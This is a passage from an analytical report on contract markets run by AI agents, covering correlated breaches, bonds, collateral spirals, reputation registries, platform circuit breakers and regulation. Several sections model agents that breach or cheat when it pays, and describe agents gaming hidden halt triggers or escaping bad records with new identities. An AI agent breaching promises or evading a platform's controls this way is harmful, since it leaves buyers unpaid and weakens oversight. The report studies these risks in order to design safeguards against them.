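Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, another co-author, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. *The coverage gap* reports that they cannot price the risk of a fault in a widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once.

Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. They want regulators and the Lloyd's insurance market to commission models of AI catastrophes and track insurers' total exposure. Insurers would use agents' scores in performance tests to set prices, and add a charge for the risk of many claims at once. Policies would have to state what happens when a model provider fails. These steps would help an insurer notice, before it sells cover to a thousand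 clients, that they all use the same model.

The report suggests other sources of money for the largest disasters. Leading AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its members own and fund. Catastrophe bonds are another option. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose the money they put up if a specified disaster happens. Governments could cover losses beyond a certain size, as some did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers restricted terrorism cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which US nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents.

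The report discusses these tools for events such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, but they could also suit a wave of broken contracts. The money has to come from parties who are not themselves in breach. A mutual insurer funded by the thousand sellers could not cover the losses if they all breached on the same afternoon, but one funded by developers still could.

Joint failure can be insured, but the larger reserve raises the price. If a failed contract costs the buyer 30, claims average 0.60 per contract whether failures are independent or joint. Covering 50 failures requires 1,500 in reserve. If that money costs 10% a year, holding it for a month adds about 1 cent to the price of each contract. Covering all thousand contracts requires 30,000 and adds about 25 cents. Investors would probably demand more for risking a rare but total loss, and the fund would still have to pay within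 hours to help buyers that were short of cash.

### When the collateral loses value

The bonds described so far are assumed to keep their value, but many schemes for AI agents hold deposits in crypto tokens, whose prices can fall just when a platform needs the money.

In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen explained how such falls lead to further falls, a process called the loss spiral. Suppose a trader has 10 and borrows 90 to hold assets worth 100, and its lender requires the trader's own money to be at least 10% of the position. If the assets lose 5% of their value, the trader has 5 left and can hold only 50 of assets, so it has to sell 45. These sales lower the price again and hurt other traders who hold the same assets.

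A margin spiral makes the forced selling worse. Lenders often cannot tell whether a price fell because of bad news or forced selling, so they demand more collateral when price swings grow. This protects each lender but can force all the traders to sell at once. If the lender in the example raises its requirement to 20%, the trader can hold only 25 and has to sell 70.

Crypto markets went through something like this on 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by about 14%. Exchanges automatically closed the positions of traders whose collateral no longer covered their losses, which added to the selling. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion in forced closures within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Some exchanges could not find buyers quickly enough to cover the losses, so they also closed profitable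 positions on the other side, including some that traders held as protection against losses elsewhere.

The collateral caused part of the trouble. Some traders had posted USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. Its price dropped to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the collateral at its own market's price, so it closed positions that would have stayed open at the outside price. It later paid affected customers about $283 million.

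If the thousand sellers had posted their bonds of 15 in that token, the bonds would have been worth 9.75 at the lowest price. At a market price of 130, a seller gains 10 by breaching. Agents that valued the token at its lowest price would therefore all have breached, although the price of the goods was still well below 145. The platform might instead demand another 5.25 from each seller to restore the bonds to 15. A thousand agents on the same model might then sell the same assets to raise the money, and some would fail to pay in time.

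A platform can avoid much of this by holding bonds in ordinary currency, or at least by checking several markets before it marks a token down. A bond in the good itself would be stronger still. Suppose each seller deposits 15% of a unit, worth 15 when the price is 100. The deposit gains value as the price rises, and breach pays only when

(*S* − 100)/3 > 0.15*S*, or *S* > 182 (approximately).

The same initial deposit therefore raises the breaking point from 145 to 182. This works for grain or computing time, but it hardly works for a machine.

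Raising bonds as the price of the good rises is riskier. To prevent breach at 160, the platform would need 20 from each seller instead of 15, or 5,000 more in total. Sellers that already own the goods can deliver without loss, but may not have the cash for a larger bond. If the platform treats a missed payment as a breach, it can turn sound sellers into defaulters. Clearing houses make such demands routinely, but their members are mostly large firms with access to credit. A platform could reduce this risk by letting sellers prove they hold the goods instead of paying the extra cash.

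### The cost of locked money

If the seller can borrow at 10% a year, a bond of 15 for one month costs it about 0.13 per contract, or 125 for all thousand contracts. If the price reaches 130, the bonds spare the buyers a cascade of about 430 further defaults. If each of those defaults would destroy 10 in value through legal costs and lost work, the bonds are worth their cost when the chance of the price reaching 130 that month exceeds about 3%.

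The cost is less acceptable for a small firm that can borrow only at 60% a year. The same bond would cost it 0.75 a month, which would take most of a profit of 1 per contract. The firm might raise its price, lose the business to a larger rival or leave the platform. In their simulation, Hua, Peng and colleagues assumed that the chance of a provider posting collateral fell from 90% when the amount was tiny to 10% when it equalled the value of the whole job. Those assumptions reflect a real obstacle.

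Protecting against joint failures also leaves most of the money idle. One of Bindschaedler and colleagues' sample agreements locks up $10,000 to back a maximum payout of $1,000. A bond larger than a single maximum payout further reduced unpaid damage only when several failures happened together. When failures were isolated, the share of the bond in use fell from 67% to 3% across the sizes they tried.

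Small sellers could pay someone else to post the bond, as building contractors do with surety companies. Hu and Chen's insurers would do this, but a surety that backs all thousand sellers has the same problem as the common fund. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes capping an agent's total outstanding penalties based on how well it resists manipulation in tests. An agent that scored well could then trade without tying up cash, but the cap would not compensate buyers. Copies of one model would also tend to get similar scores, so the platform could not use the tests to predict which of the thousand sellers would breach first.

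A platform could exempt small contracts instead, since nobody needs a bond for a five-cent payment that settles at once. The exemption would have to depend on a firm's total obligations, or a large seller would split its business into small contracts to avoid the bond. Requiring the same bond from everyone is simpler, but it could leave buyers dependent on a few large sellers, and the failure of any one would be harder to absorb.

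## Reputation in marketplaces where AI agents can change identity

Locking up money in a bond is expensive, especially for small sellers. Reputation requires no deposit, so it could be the cheapest of the four measures, provided that an agent that breaks its promises loses business it cannot easily win back. This is hard to ensure on the open networks where many AI agents now register, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

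### Why future business can enforce a promise

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 how a market can enforce promises without courts. If buyers pay somewhat more than good work costs, an honest seller earns extra profit on every future sale. A seller that cheats makes a larger profit once but then loses its customers, so honesty is more profitable as long as the future profits are worth more than the one-off gain. A seller that earns no extra profit has none to lose by cheating, so very low prices can make promises less reliable.

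Suppose each of the thousand sellers in the earlier example earns a profit of 1 on a new contract every month, and has a 5% chance each month of going out of business for some unrelated reason. Its future business is then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19.

At a market price of 130, a seller gains 10 by breaching. If breaching would lose it all its customers, it delivers instead, because it would forfeit future business worth 19. This potential loss deters breach as a bond of 19 would, but without a deposit, and breaching becomes profitable only above a market price of 157.

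Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that the threat of losing a reputation is weaker when sellers can easily take new names. A seller that breaches can return as a newcomer, so it loses only the advantages that established sellers have over newcomers. To deter breaches, buyers therefore have to distrust every newcomer for a while, which also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

That cost can be large. If newcomers earn no profit for their first *n* months, changing names costs a seller 19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). This exceeds the gain of 10 only if *n* is at least 15, so every honest new seller would have to work for over a year without profit. An entry fee of just over 10 would deter name changes equally well, but might keep out honest sellers with little money. Friedman and Resnick also considered giving each person a single free identity that cannot be replaced, which requires an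 intermediary to ensure that nobody gets two. Similarly, a depositor that left a coalition in Fu and colleagues' bank runs could not rejoin.

### What the agent registries record

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard intended to help AI agents find and assess unfamiliar agents. It defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, such as another party repeating the agent's work.

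An early version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* let clients rate an agent only with its authorisation. It warned that Sybil attacks, in which one actor uses many false identities to gain influence or fake a reputation, would still be possible. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped that requirement. Anyone can now rate an agent except its owner and approved operators, but an owner can get round that rule by opening another wallet. Owners can also transfer identity tokens, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

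By 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback on 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, while Base had 11% of the identities and 79% of the feedback.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the activity in those records is little help in deciding whom to trust.

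| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
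| Typical cost of posting feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Jin and colleagues counted fewer agents on Ethereum and Base almost three months later, so the two teams must have used different methods. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains, which left client feedback as the only signal.

They flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. This may catch some honest people, because an exchange can send unrelated customers their first coins from a single account. But in the largest groups, the reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks automated. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that an x402 payment in the dollar token USDC requires.

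A single reviewer can also distort an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 pieces of feedback averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping scores at 100 would stop this attack, but the typical agent has so few ratings that one extra perfect score would lift its average above 90. Reviewers also label their numbers inconsistently, some as scores out of 100 and others as revenue in dollars.

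Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of a real transaction and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. These changes would make scores harder to fake, but would not stop an agent from abandoning an identity with a bad score. Agents registered on several blockchains had scores that were unrelated from one blockchain to another, so an agent with a poor record on one can already look respectable on another.

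### Limiting payments by trust

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve system limits how much money an agent can receive according to how much trust other agents have placed in it, instead of identifying false reviewers.

The system keeps a network of links between agents, each with a capacity in money. Suppose agent A trusts B with up to 10, and B trusts C with up to 6. A can then pay C up to 6, even if they have never dealt with each other. The money goes straight to C, but the software reserves capacity equal to the payment on both links until A reports on the work. A good report frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from A to C with capacity equal to the payment. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity. If A reports nothing before a deadline, the software frees the capacity without adding a link.

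False identities can declare unlimited trust in one another, but honest agents' money can reach them only through links that honest agents created. If those links have a total capacity of 20, honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any moment. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this limit stayed the same with 10,000 false identities, whereas under two simple scoring rules the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities. A new seller can buy its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, a version of the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered.

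A dishonest buyer could use false complaints to destroy the trust between honest agents, but it must first pay honest sellers and give them good reports. Limiting the length of each chain of links caps the damage at a fixed multiple of what the buyer has paid.

The system is not yet practical for most agents. It found a route for at most half of the sample payments in a trust network based on real Ethereum transactions, but for nearly all of them in larger, denser artificial networks. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while the average x402 payment on Base was about $0.055. The system limits the money at risk at any one moment, but not total losses. If buyers fail to notice a fraud before the deadline, the seller gets its capacity back and can cheat them again.

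AgentValve would do little about the thousand sellers, because they have good records. If a buyer has paid the same seller 100 a month for a year and always left a good report, the direct link between them has grown to 1,200. AgentValve would approve the next payment of 100 from every buyer, even if all the sellers were about to breach.

### A good record as a temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a good reputation can both deter cheating and make it more profitable. An agent with better scores and a longer record gets more business, so it has more to lose if clients leave. But clients also entrust it with more money, which increases the amount it could take.

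In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. Let *v* be the value of the business that clients entrust to it, and *k* the stake it must post per unit of that business. If it works honestly, it earns a fee *f* per unit, pays a capital cost *a* on each unit of stake, and spends something on doing the work well. If it cheats, it takes a share *θ* of the business, loses the stake and pays a cost *R* to re-enter the market. Leaving out the cost of doing the work well, the agent's income this period is

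honest work: *fv* − *akv*

cheating: (*θ* − *k*)*v* − *R*.

At the largest possible volume, *V*, the two are equal when

*k* = (*θ* − *f* − *R*/*V*)/(1 − *a*).

This is the short-run staking threshold. Suppose the maximum volume is 1, the agent can take half of it, the fee is 0.05, re-entry costs 0.1 and capital costs 0.02. Then

*k* = (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98 = 0.357,

or about 36% of volume. With that stake, the agent earns about 0.043 either way.

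An agent with less business needs a smaller stake, even as a share of its volume. At a volume of 0.5, the same calculation gives 26%. Below about 0.22, the agent needs no stake, because re-entering the market would cost it more than it would gain by cheating. Platforms may therefore be wrong to ask their most trusted agents for the least security.

The calculation leaves out future income and the effort a cheat saves by not doing good work. An honest agent keeps its reputation and the income that comes with it, which reduces the stake needed. A cheat can still earn income under its new or damaged identity, and this and the saved effort increase the stake needed. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 36%.

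Gatta and colleagues' full model includes these effects. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, whether a better reputation deters cheating depends mainly on how much the agent values future income. If it values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's, the fees on one unit of continuing business are worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, twice the 0.5 it could take by cheating, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. At 80%, the fees are worth only 0.25, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. An agent whose owner plans to shut it down soon would be in this position.

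Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically, with a fee of 6% and an agent that could take 70% of its volume. Larger stakes and greater patience each generally made cheating the best choice for fewer agents. Forcing a cheat to start again with a blank record generally worked better than letting it continue with a damaged one. In this model a new identity starts with almost no business, so the result need not contradict Friedman and Resnick.

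Stakes also have a downside for honest clients. Tying up capital makes extra business less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to improve its reputation and puts less effort into its work. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Their results are theoretical, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data from a real market of AI agents.

A seller could also exploit a good record by suddenly taking on more work. If a seller that normally handles one contract a month signs five, it gains 50 by breaching them all at a price of 130, while its usual future business is still worth only 19. A platform could prevent this by limiting each seller's open contracts to a small multiple of its normal volume.

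### Shared blame

A seller that breaches may not lose its customers if many other sellers breach at the same time. In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investments, even when their own information favors a different choice. A manager who loses money may look unlucky rather than incompetent if everyone else loses money too.

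Buyers may also have no better choice than to forgive. In 2007, Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described a similar problem among banks. When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, but when many fail together there are too few healthy buyers, so the government has more reason to rescue them. Banks that expect this have an incentive to take the same risks as one another.

The thousand sellers could have the same incentive. Suppose buyers use a seller that has breached only when no other seller has room, and each seller that delivered can take on 25% more business. If 500 sellers breach, the other 500 can serve only 625 buyers, so the remaining 375 have to return to sellers that breached.

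| Sellers that breach | Breaching sellers that keep their business | Average loss of future business |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 19 |
| 300 | 42% | 11.1 |
| 400 | 63% | 7.1 |
| 500 | 75% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | All | 0 |

At a price of 130, the gain of 10 exceeds the average loss once about 322 sellers breach. After that, each breach makes breaching more attractive to the remaining sellers. Ethereum's correlation penalty has the opposite effect, so copies of one model that expect to act alike have a reason to deliver under it. If only their reputation is at stake, they have a reason to breach.

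This example assumes that buyers have to stay in the market. If they can leave the platform or buy a different product, a mass breach could ruin the sellers' business for good. But a platform can't rely on buyers leaving. It should not accept smaller bonds from sellers with good records, since those records may be worth least during a mass breach, which the bonds are meant to prevent.

### Whose reputation should suffer

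A platform could make a loss of reputation last longer by attaching reputation to the agent's principal, which is harder to replace than the agent's name. The principal is the obvious choice because it writes the agent's instructions and keeps the profit from a breach. But firms can conceal their identity with new wallets or shell companies, so this may require a legal duty to identify each agent's owner.

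A marketplace could also attach reputation to the language model an agent runs on. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature does not include its model, although agents can behave very differently on different models. An agent with a year of good ratings could switch to a cheaper model and keep its score. Listing the model in each record would reveal the switch, if the agent could prove which model it was using.

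A single reputation score for all sellers on the same model would barely deter an individual seller from breaching. Suppose a breach earns the seller 10 but costs all the sellers on the model a total of 19 in lost business. The seller that breached bears only a thousandth of that loss, or 0.019.

The model's developer has a stronger incentive to prevent a mass breach, and so a reason to train the model to keep its promises. If it earns 0.1 on each contract, its future fees from the thousand sellers are worth 1,900. A mass breach would put that income at risk, and the developer would get none of the sellers' gain of 10,000. But the developer may not control the instructions a principal gives the model, and if only a few developers supply good models, buyers may again have no real alternative.

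Blaming the model could also hurt sound agents. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that every seller on a model breaches at 130, and a 50% chance that the choice depends on the principal and only one seller in ten breaches. After seeing one breach, the buyer should put the chance that the whole model is at fault at

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

It would then avoid all sellers on that model, even though nine in ten might be reliable. But if it sees another seller on the same model deliver at 130, it can rule out that they all breach. Records would therefore be more useful if they included the market price at the time of delivery as well as the model. A seller that had delivered at a loss could then show that it deserved to keep its customers.

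### Reputation compared with contracts and mediation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reputation and other arrangements lead AI agents to cooperate. Six language models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

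In the reputation games, players met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent choices. One version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the repeated games, players kept the same partner.

With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them under rules they knew in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector that has to pay its partner 2 points ends up with 1 point instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

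In the table, 0 means the points players get when everyone defects, and 1 means the points they get when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' behaviour | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own choices only | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. Reputation did badly partly because the models punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no record. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players would do. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may also struggle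 to use long histories, since showing them more past rounds reduced cooperation.

The comparison favours contracts in one respect, because the software always enforced the agreed payments, whereas a real contract would need a bond or a court to enforce them. It also favours reputation, because each player's record followed it and no player could return under a new name. The models are also well behind the best current ones, which may make better use of a partner's record.

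Without any of these arrangements, the five newer models nearly always defected, even though they came from four companies. This suggests that the instruction to maximise points mattered more than the choice of model, which gives some support to holding principals responsible for a breach.

The prospect of many more deals with one seller may protect a buyer more than that seller's public score does. Relying on one seller is usually risky, but it adds little risk when all the available sellers run on the same model.

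## Whether developers, platforms or law should impose the measures

Without anyone's permission, a buyer can demand a bond or stay with a seller it trusts, but it cannot halt other people's contracts, limit how many sellers leave in a day or extend its customers' deadlines. Those measures need somebody with power over many parties, such as the developers who make the models, the platforms that host the contracts, or lawmakers. The alternative is to leave the parties to protect themselves.

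### Training agents to keep their contracts

Developers could train agents not to breach contracts. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when a principal tells them not to. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only to obey its principal would not. The paper proposes that the law give agents duties of their own, without necessarily giving them rights.

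Breach of contract is a harder case than crime, because lawyers disagree about whether it is wrong to break a contract if you pay damages. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. Others think a promise is binding in itself. An agent trained on their view would refuse the offer of 150 in the earlier machine example and deliver to the buyer who values the machine at 120.

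Even under Holmes's view, the thousand sellers would have no reason to breach if their agents paid what they owed. At a price of 130, a seller gains 10 by breaching only because it expects to pay 20 of the buyer's loss of 30. An agent trained to pay the full 30 immediately, without waiting for a lawsuit, would gain nothing. The buyer could put the 30 toward a replacement the same day, so no cascade would start, and the machine seller could still take its better offer. This training would not help when a seller has neither the goods nor the money.

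This remedy has an unusually wide reach because one training run affects every agent on the model, on every platform and in every country, before any agent has breached a contract. But a flaw in the training would spread just as widely. If the agents kept their promises in tests at 130 but broke them at 160, all thousand would fail together.

Developers can also put limits in the software around the model, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the harness. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and can require approval for some of them. A developer that supplies the harness could cap contract terminations at a few a day, but many firms build their own harness. Developers could also stagger updates. If a new version breached contracts more readily, releasing it to 50 sellers a day would reveal the change before most of them had it. Staggering would not help if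 every version reacted to the same price.

A developer usually sees little of the market. It may process the text an agent reads and writes, but it does not know how much cash each buyer has or what agents on rival models are doing. If the developer lets people download the model, they can run it where the developer cannot monitor it and train it to behave differently.

It may also lose customers. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the price reaches 130. A model that will breach is then worth an extra 0.50 a month to a seller, which is a lot if the seller's normal profit is 1 per contract. If 400 of the thousand sellers switch to such a model and the price rises, 120 of their buyers default, and those defaults cause about 51 more along the chain.

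Buyers have the opposite interest. The seller's gain of 10 is the buyer's uncompensated loss, so a buyer should be willing to pay up to 0.50 more for a contract with an agent that keeps its promises. A trustworthy model need not lose business if buyers can check which model a seller's agent is running, but at present they mostly cannot.

### Halts, stakes and identities on a platform

A platform can see and stop activity by agents running on many different models. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for using that power. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, mainly worry that a network of limited agents could together become as capable as a person at every kind of task without anyone noticing. They would therefore keep agents in a market that connects to the outside world only through monitored channels. Many of their proposed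 rules for that market would also apply to contracts.

The proposed circuit breakers would react to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking most of a resource. At the lowest tier of response, software raises the cost of transactions or limits the request rate of particular agents, which is close to a breach throttle. At the highest tier, it pauses all non-essential activity across the system. Full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A contracting platform would have to treat deliveries and payments as essential, or the pause would itself cause defaults.

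Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity before it could enter the market. This would prevent agents from escaping a bad reputation by returning under a new name, as they can on open registries. If an agent proved untrustworthy, the platform could revoke its credentials and freeze its assets.

Agents would also post a stake in escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had been malicious or negligent, the stake would go to an insurance pool or the injured party. That test may not cover a seller that breaches to save 10, since it has neither attacked anyone nor been careless. A platform for contracts would do better to make forfeiture depend on missed delivery.

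Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers for intervention to change over time and stay hidden from the agents. If agents knew that 50 notices an hour caused a halt, a group of them could send 49. Secrecy would prevent that, but agents might still rush to leave for fear of a halt. The SEC saw the same problem in withdrawal gates with no threshold.

The plan is untested, and its proponents identify two weaknesses. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for certified agents. Whoever controls the central system could also misuse it.

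### The London nickel market in March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) used powers of this kind in March 2022, two weeks after Russia, a large nickel producer, invaded Ukraine. Several firms, above all the Chinese metals group Tsingshan, held large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. As the price rose, they had to buy nickel or put up more collateral. The price closed at about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March and $48,000 on Monday. Early on Tuesday it briefly passed $100,000.

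The LME stopped nickel trading at 8:15 that morning. Shortly after noon, it announced it would cancel every trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. At the morning's prices, its clearing house would have had to demand $19.75 billion in extra collateral, and the exchange expected several members to default. Cancelling the trades returned the price to Monday's close. Trading resumed on 16 March.

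This may well have prevented a default cascade, and no legislature could have acted in four hours. But traders who had sold nickel at high prices that morning bore the cost. The hedge fund Elliott Associates sued for $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street sued for about $15 million.

Critics also said the LME had a conflict of interest. Its members included brokers who would have had to find the extra collateral, and its clearing house would have had to deal with any defaults. Cliff Asness of the investment firm AQR accused the exchange of reversing trades to save its friends. The LME said it had acted for the market as a whole.

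The High Court in London dismissed both claims in November 2023. It held that the exchange had the power under its rules to cancel the trades, had made a rational decision, and had no duty to consult the traders first. The Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024.

Although a court ruled that the LME had acted lawfully, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £9.2 million in March 2025 for inadequate controls. Only fairly junior staff were on duty overnight, and they had suspended the price bands, automatic limits that should have slowed the rise. The exchange also could not see most of Tsingshan's position, because the company held it through private deals with banks.

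A contracting platform would face the same temptations, since it earns fees from the firms it might rescue. The earlier proposal to apply each pause to termination notices from the previous 24 hours resembles the LME's cancellation, but it would be easier to defend because every seller would know beforehand that notices become final only after a day. The platform could also hide its triggers from agents but lodge them with an outside auditor, who could later confirm that it had not changed them to help a favoured customer.

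### How stock markets divide control

Securities law divides control of automated trading among several parties. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to the broker through which orders reach an exchange. Before then, some brokers let customers' computers trade under the broker's name without checking the orders. The rule requires brokers to have checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

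The US trading firm Knight Capital showed how such controls can fail. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, it had installed new software on only seven of its eight order servers. A setting that switched on the new function also activated an old, faulty one on the remaining server. That server did not register when customer orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

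According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Its staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

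Knight's failure shows the risk of staggered updates, because running two versions side by side caused the fault. It also shows that a limit works only if it can automatically block the action. A cap on breaches that appears only in an agent's instructions or on a manager's screen would be as ineffective as Knight's $2 million limit.

The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight bore the other losses and needed a $400 million rescue from investors. The exchange's test was narrower and more predictable than the LME's, and it left most of the cost with the firm that made the mistake.

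MiFID II, the EU's main trading law, sets out the roles of trading firms, trading venues and national regulators. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its systems, set limits and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Trading venues must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply and, in exceptional cases, cancel trades. National regulators can order a suspension if they think firms and venues have not done enough.

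For contracting agents, the closest equivalent of the broker is the company that provides the account from which an agent signs or pays. It could check each termination notice against a limit before sending it on. But a seller can also breach by doing nothing, which leaves no message to stop, whereas every order to buy shares has to pass through a broker. Checks on individual firms would also miss the main danger, because each of the thousand sellers would stay within a limit of one breach a day.

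### The case for law

The Gradient Institute found that interactions between organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Its report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims system. In the second, several organisations share a marketplace with common rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody controls.

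No single operator can halt a default cascade once it spreads across shared infrastructure. If the thousand contracts are split evenly across ten platforms, a pause on one platform leaves 900 sellers free to breach. The institute does not recommend particular laws, but it tries to identify the gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close.

Law can close some of these gaps because it binds people who never agreed to the measures. Only a law or a court order can extend a customer's deadline if the customer never joined the platform, or make a creditor wait if it never signed a standstill agreement. Law can also keep caution from being a competitive disadvantage. If every platform must require bonds, a seller cannot avoid them by moving to a rival platform.

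Governments can sometimes act quickly if they already have the power. On a Friday night in January 1980, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union. By Monday the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had ordered a two-day halt to trading in grain futures. Prices still fell when the market reopened, but traders had time to learn what the government would do for farmers.

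Designing the rules takes much longer, and mistakes can last. US exchanges and their regulator needed 24 years to reach the present thresholds for trading halts, and the SEC took nine years to repeal its gates on money market funds. AI models change within months. A law that fixed a limit of 50 breaches a day might soon be too strict for a large market or too loose for a fast one. Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by stating the goal, leaving the numbers to a regulator, and setting a date when the rule expires unless renewed.

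### Leaving it to the parties

One advantage of private contracts over general rules is that a firm knows its own finances better than a platform or regulator does. In the earlier example, bonds of 15 cost 0.125 each per month, or 125 for all thousand contracts. Only the 300 buyers with less than 30 in cash need them. If only those buyers ask for bonds, the cost falls to 37.50. At a price of 130, the other 700 sellers breach, but their buyers can afford replacements, so no further defaults follow.

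The weakness is that a buyer has no reason to count the harm its default would do to strangers. Suppose each default destroys 10 in value. A buyer at risk that considers only its own default should pay 0.125 for a bond if the chance of a price of 130 is above 1.25%. But each such default leads to about 0.43 more along the chain, so when everyone's losses are counted, the bond is worth buying if the chance is above 0.87%. The gap is small here, but it would be much larger if each default directly caused 0.9 more instead of 0.3. One default would then lead to nine others in total, and the bond would be worth buying if the chance were above 0.125%.

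A buyer may also misjudge its own risk, because it sees only its own contract and not the other 999. It might expect to borrow if its seller fails, without knowing that hundreds of other buyers would ask the same lenders on the same day.

Contract law limits what the parties can agree. US courts generally treat agreed damages as a penalty, and refuse to enforce them, if they are unreasonably large compared with the harm. In the earlier examples, the seller forfeited its bond on top of damages. At 130, a buyer that recovered its full loss of 30 and also kept a bond of 15 would collect 45, and a court might treat the bond as a penalty.

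Counting the bond towards the damages avoids the objection but weakens the deterrent. The seller loses 15 at once and expects to pay two thirds of the remaining 15, for a total of 25, so it still gains 5 by breaching. To remove that gain, the bond would have to cover the whole loss of 30. A fine that grows when unrelated parties also breach, like Ethereum's correlation penalty, would be even harder to defend as compensation to one buyer and may need to be authorised by statute.

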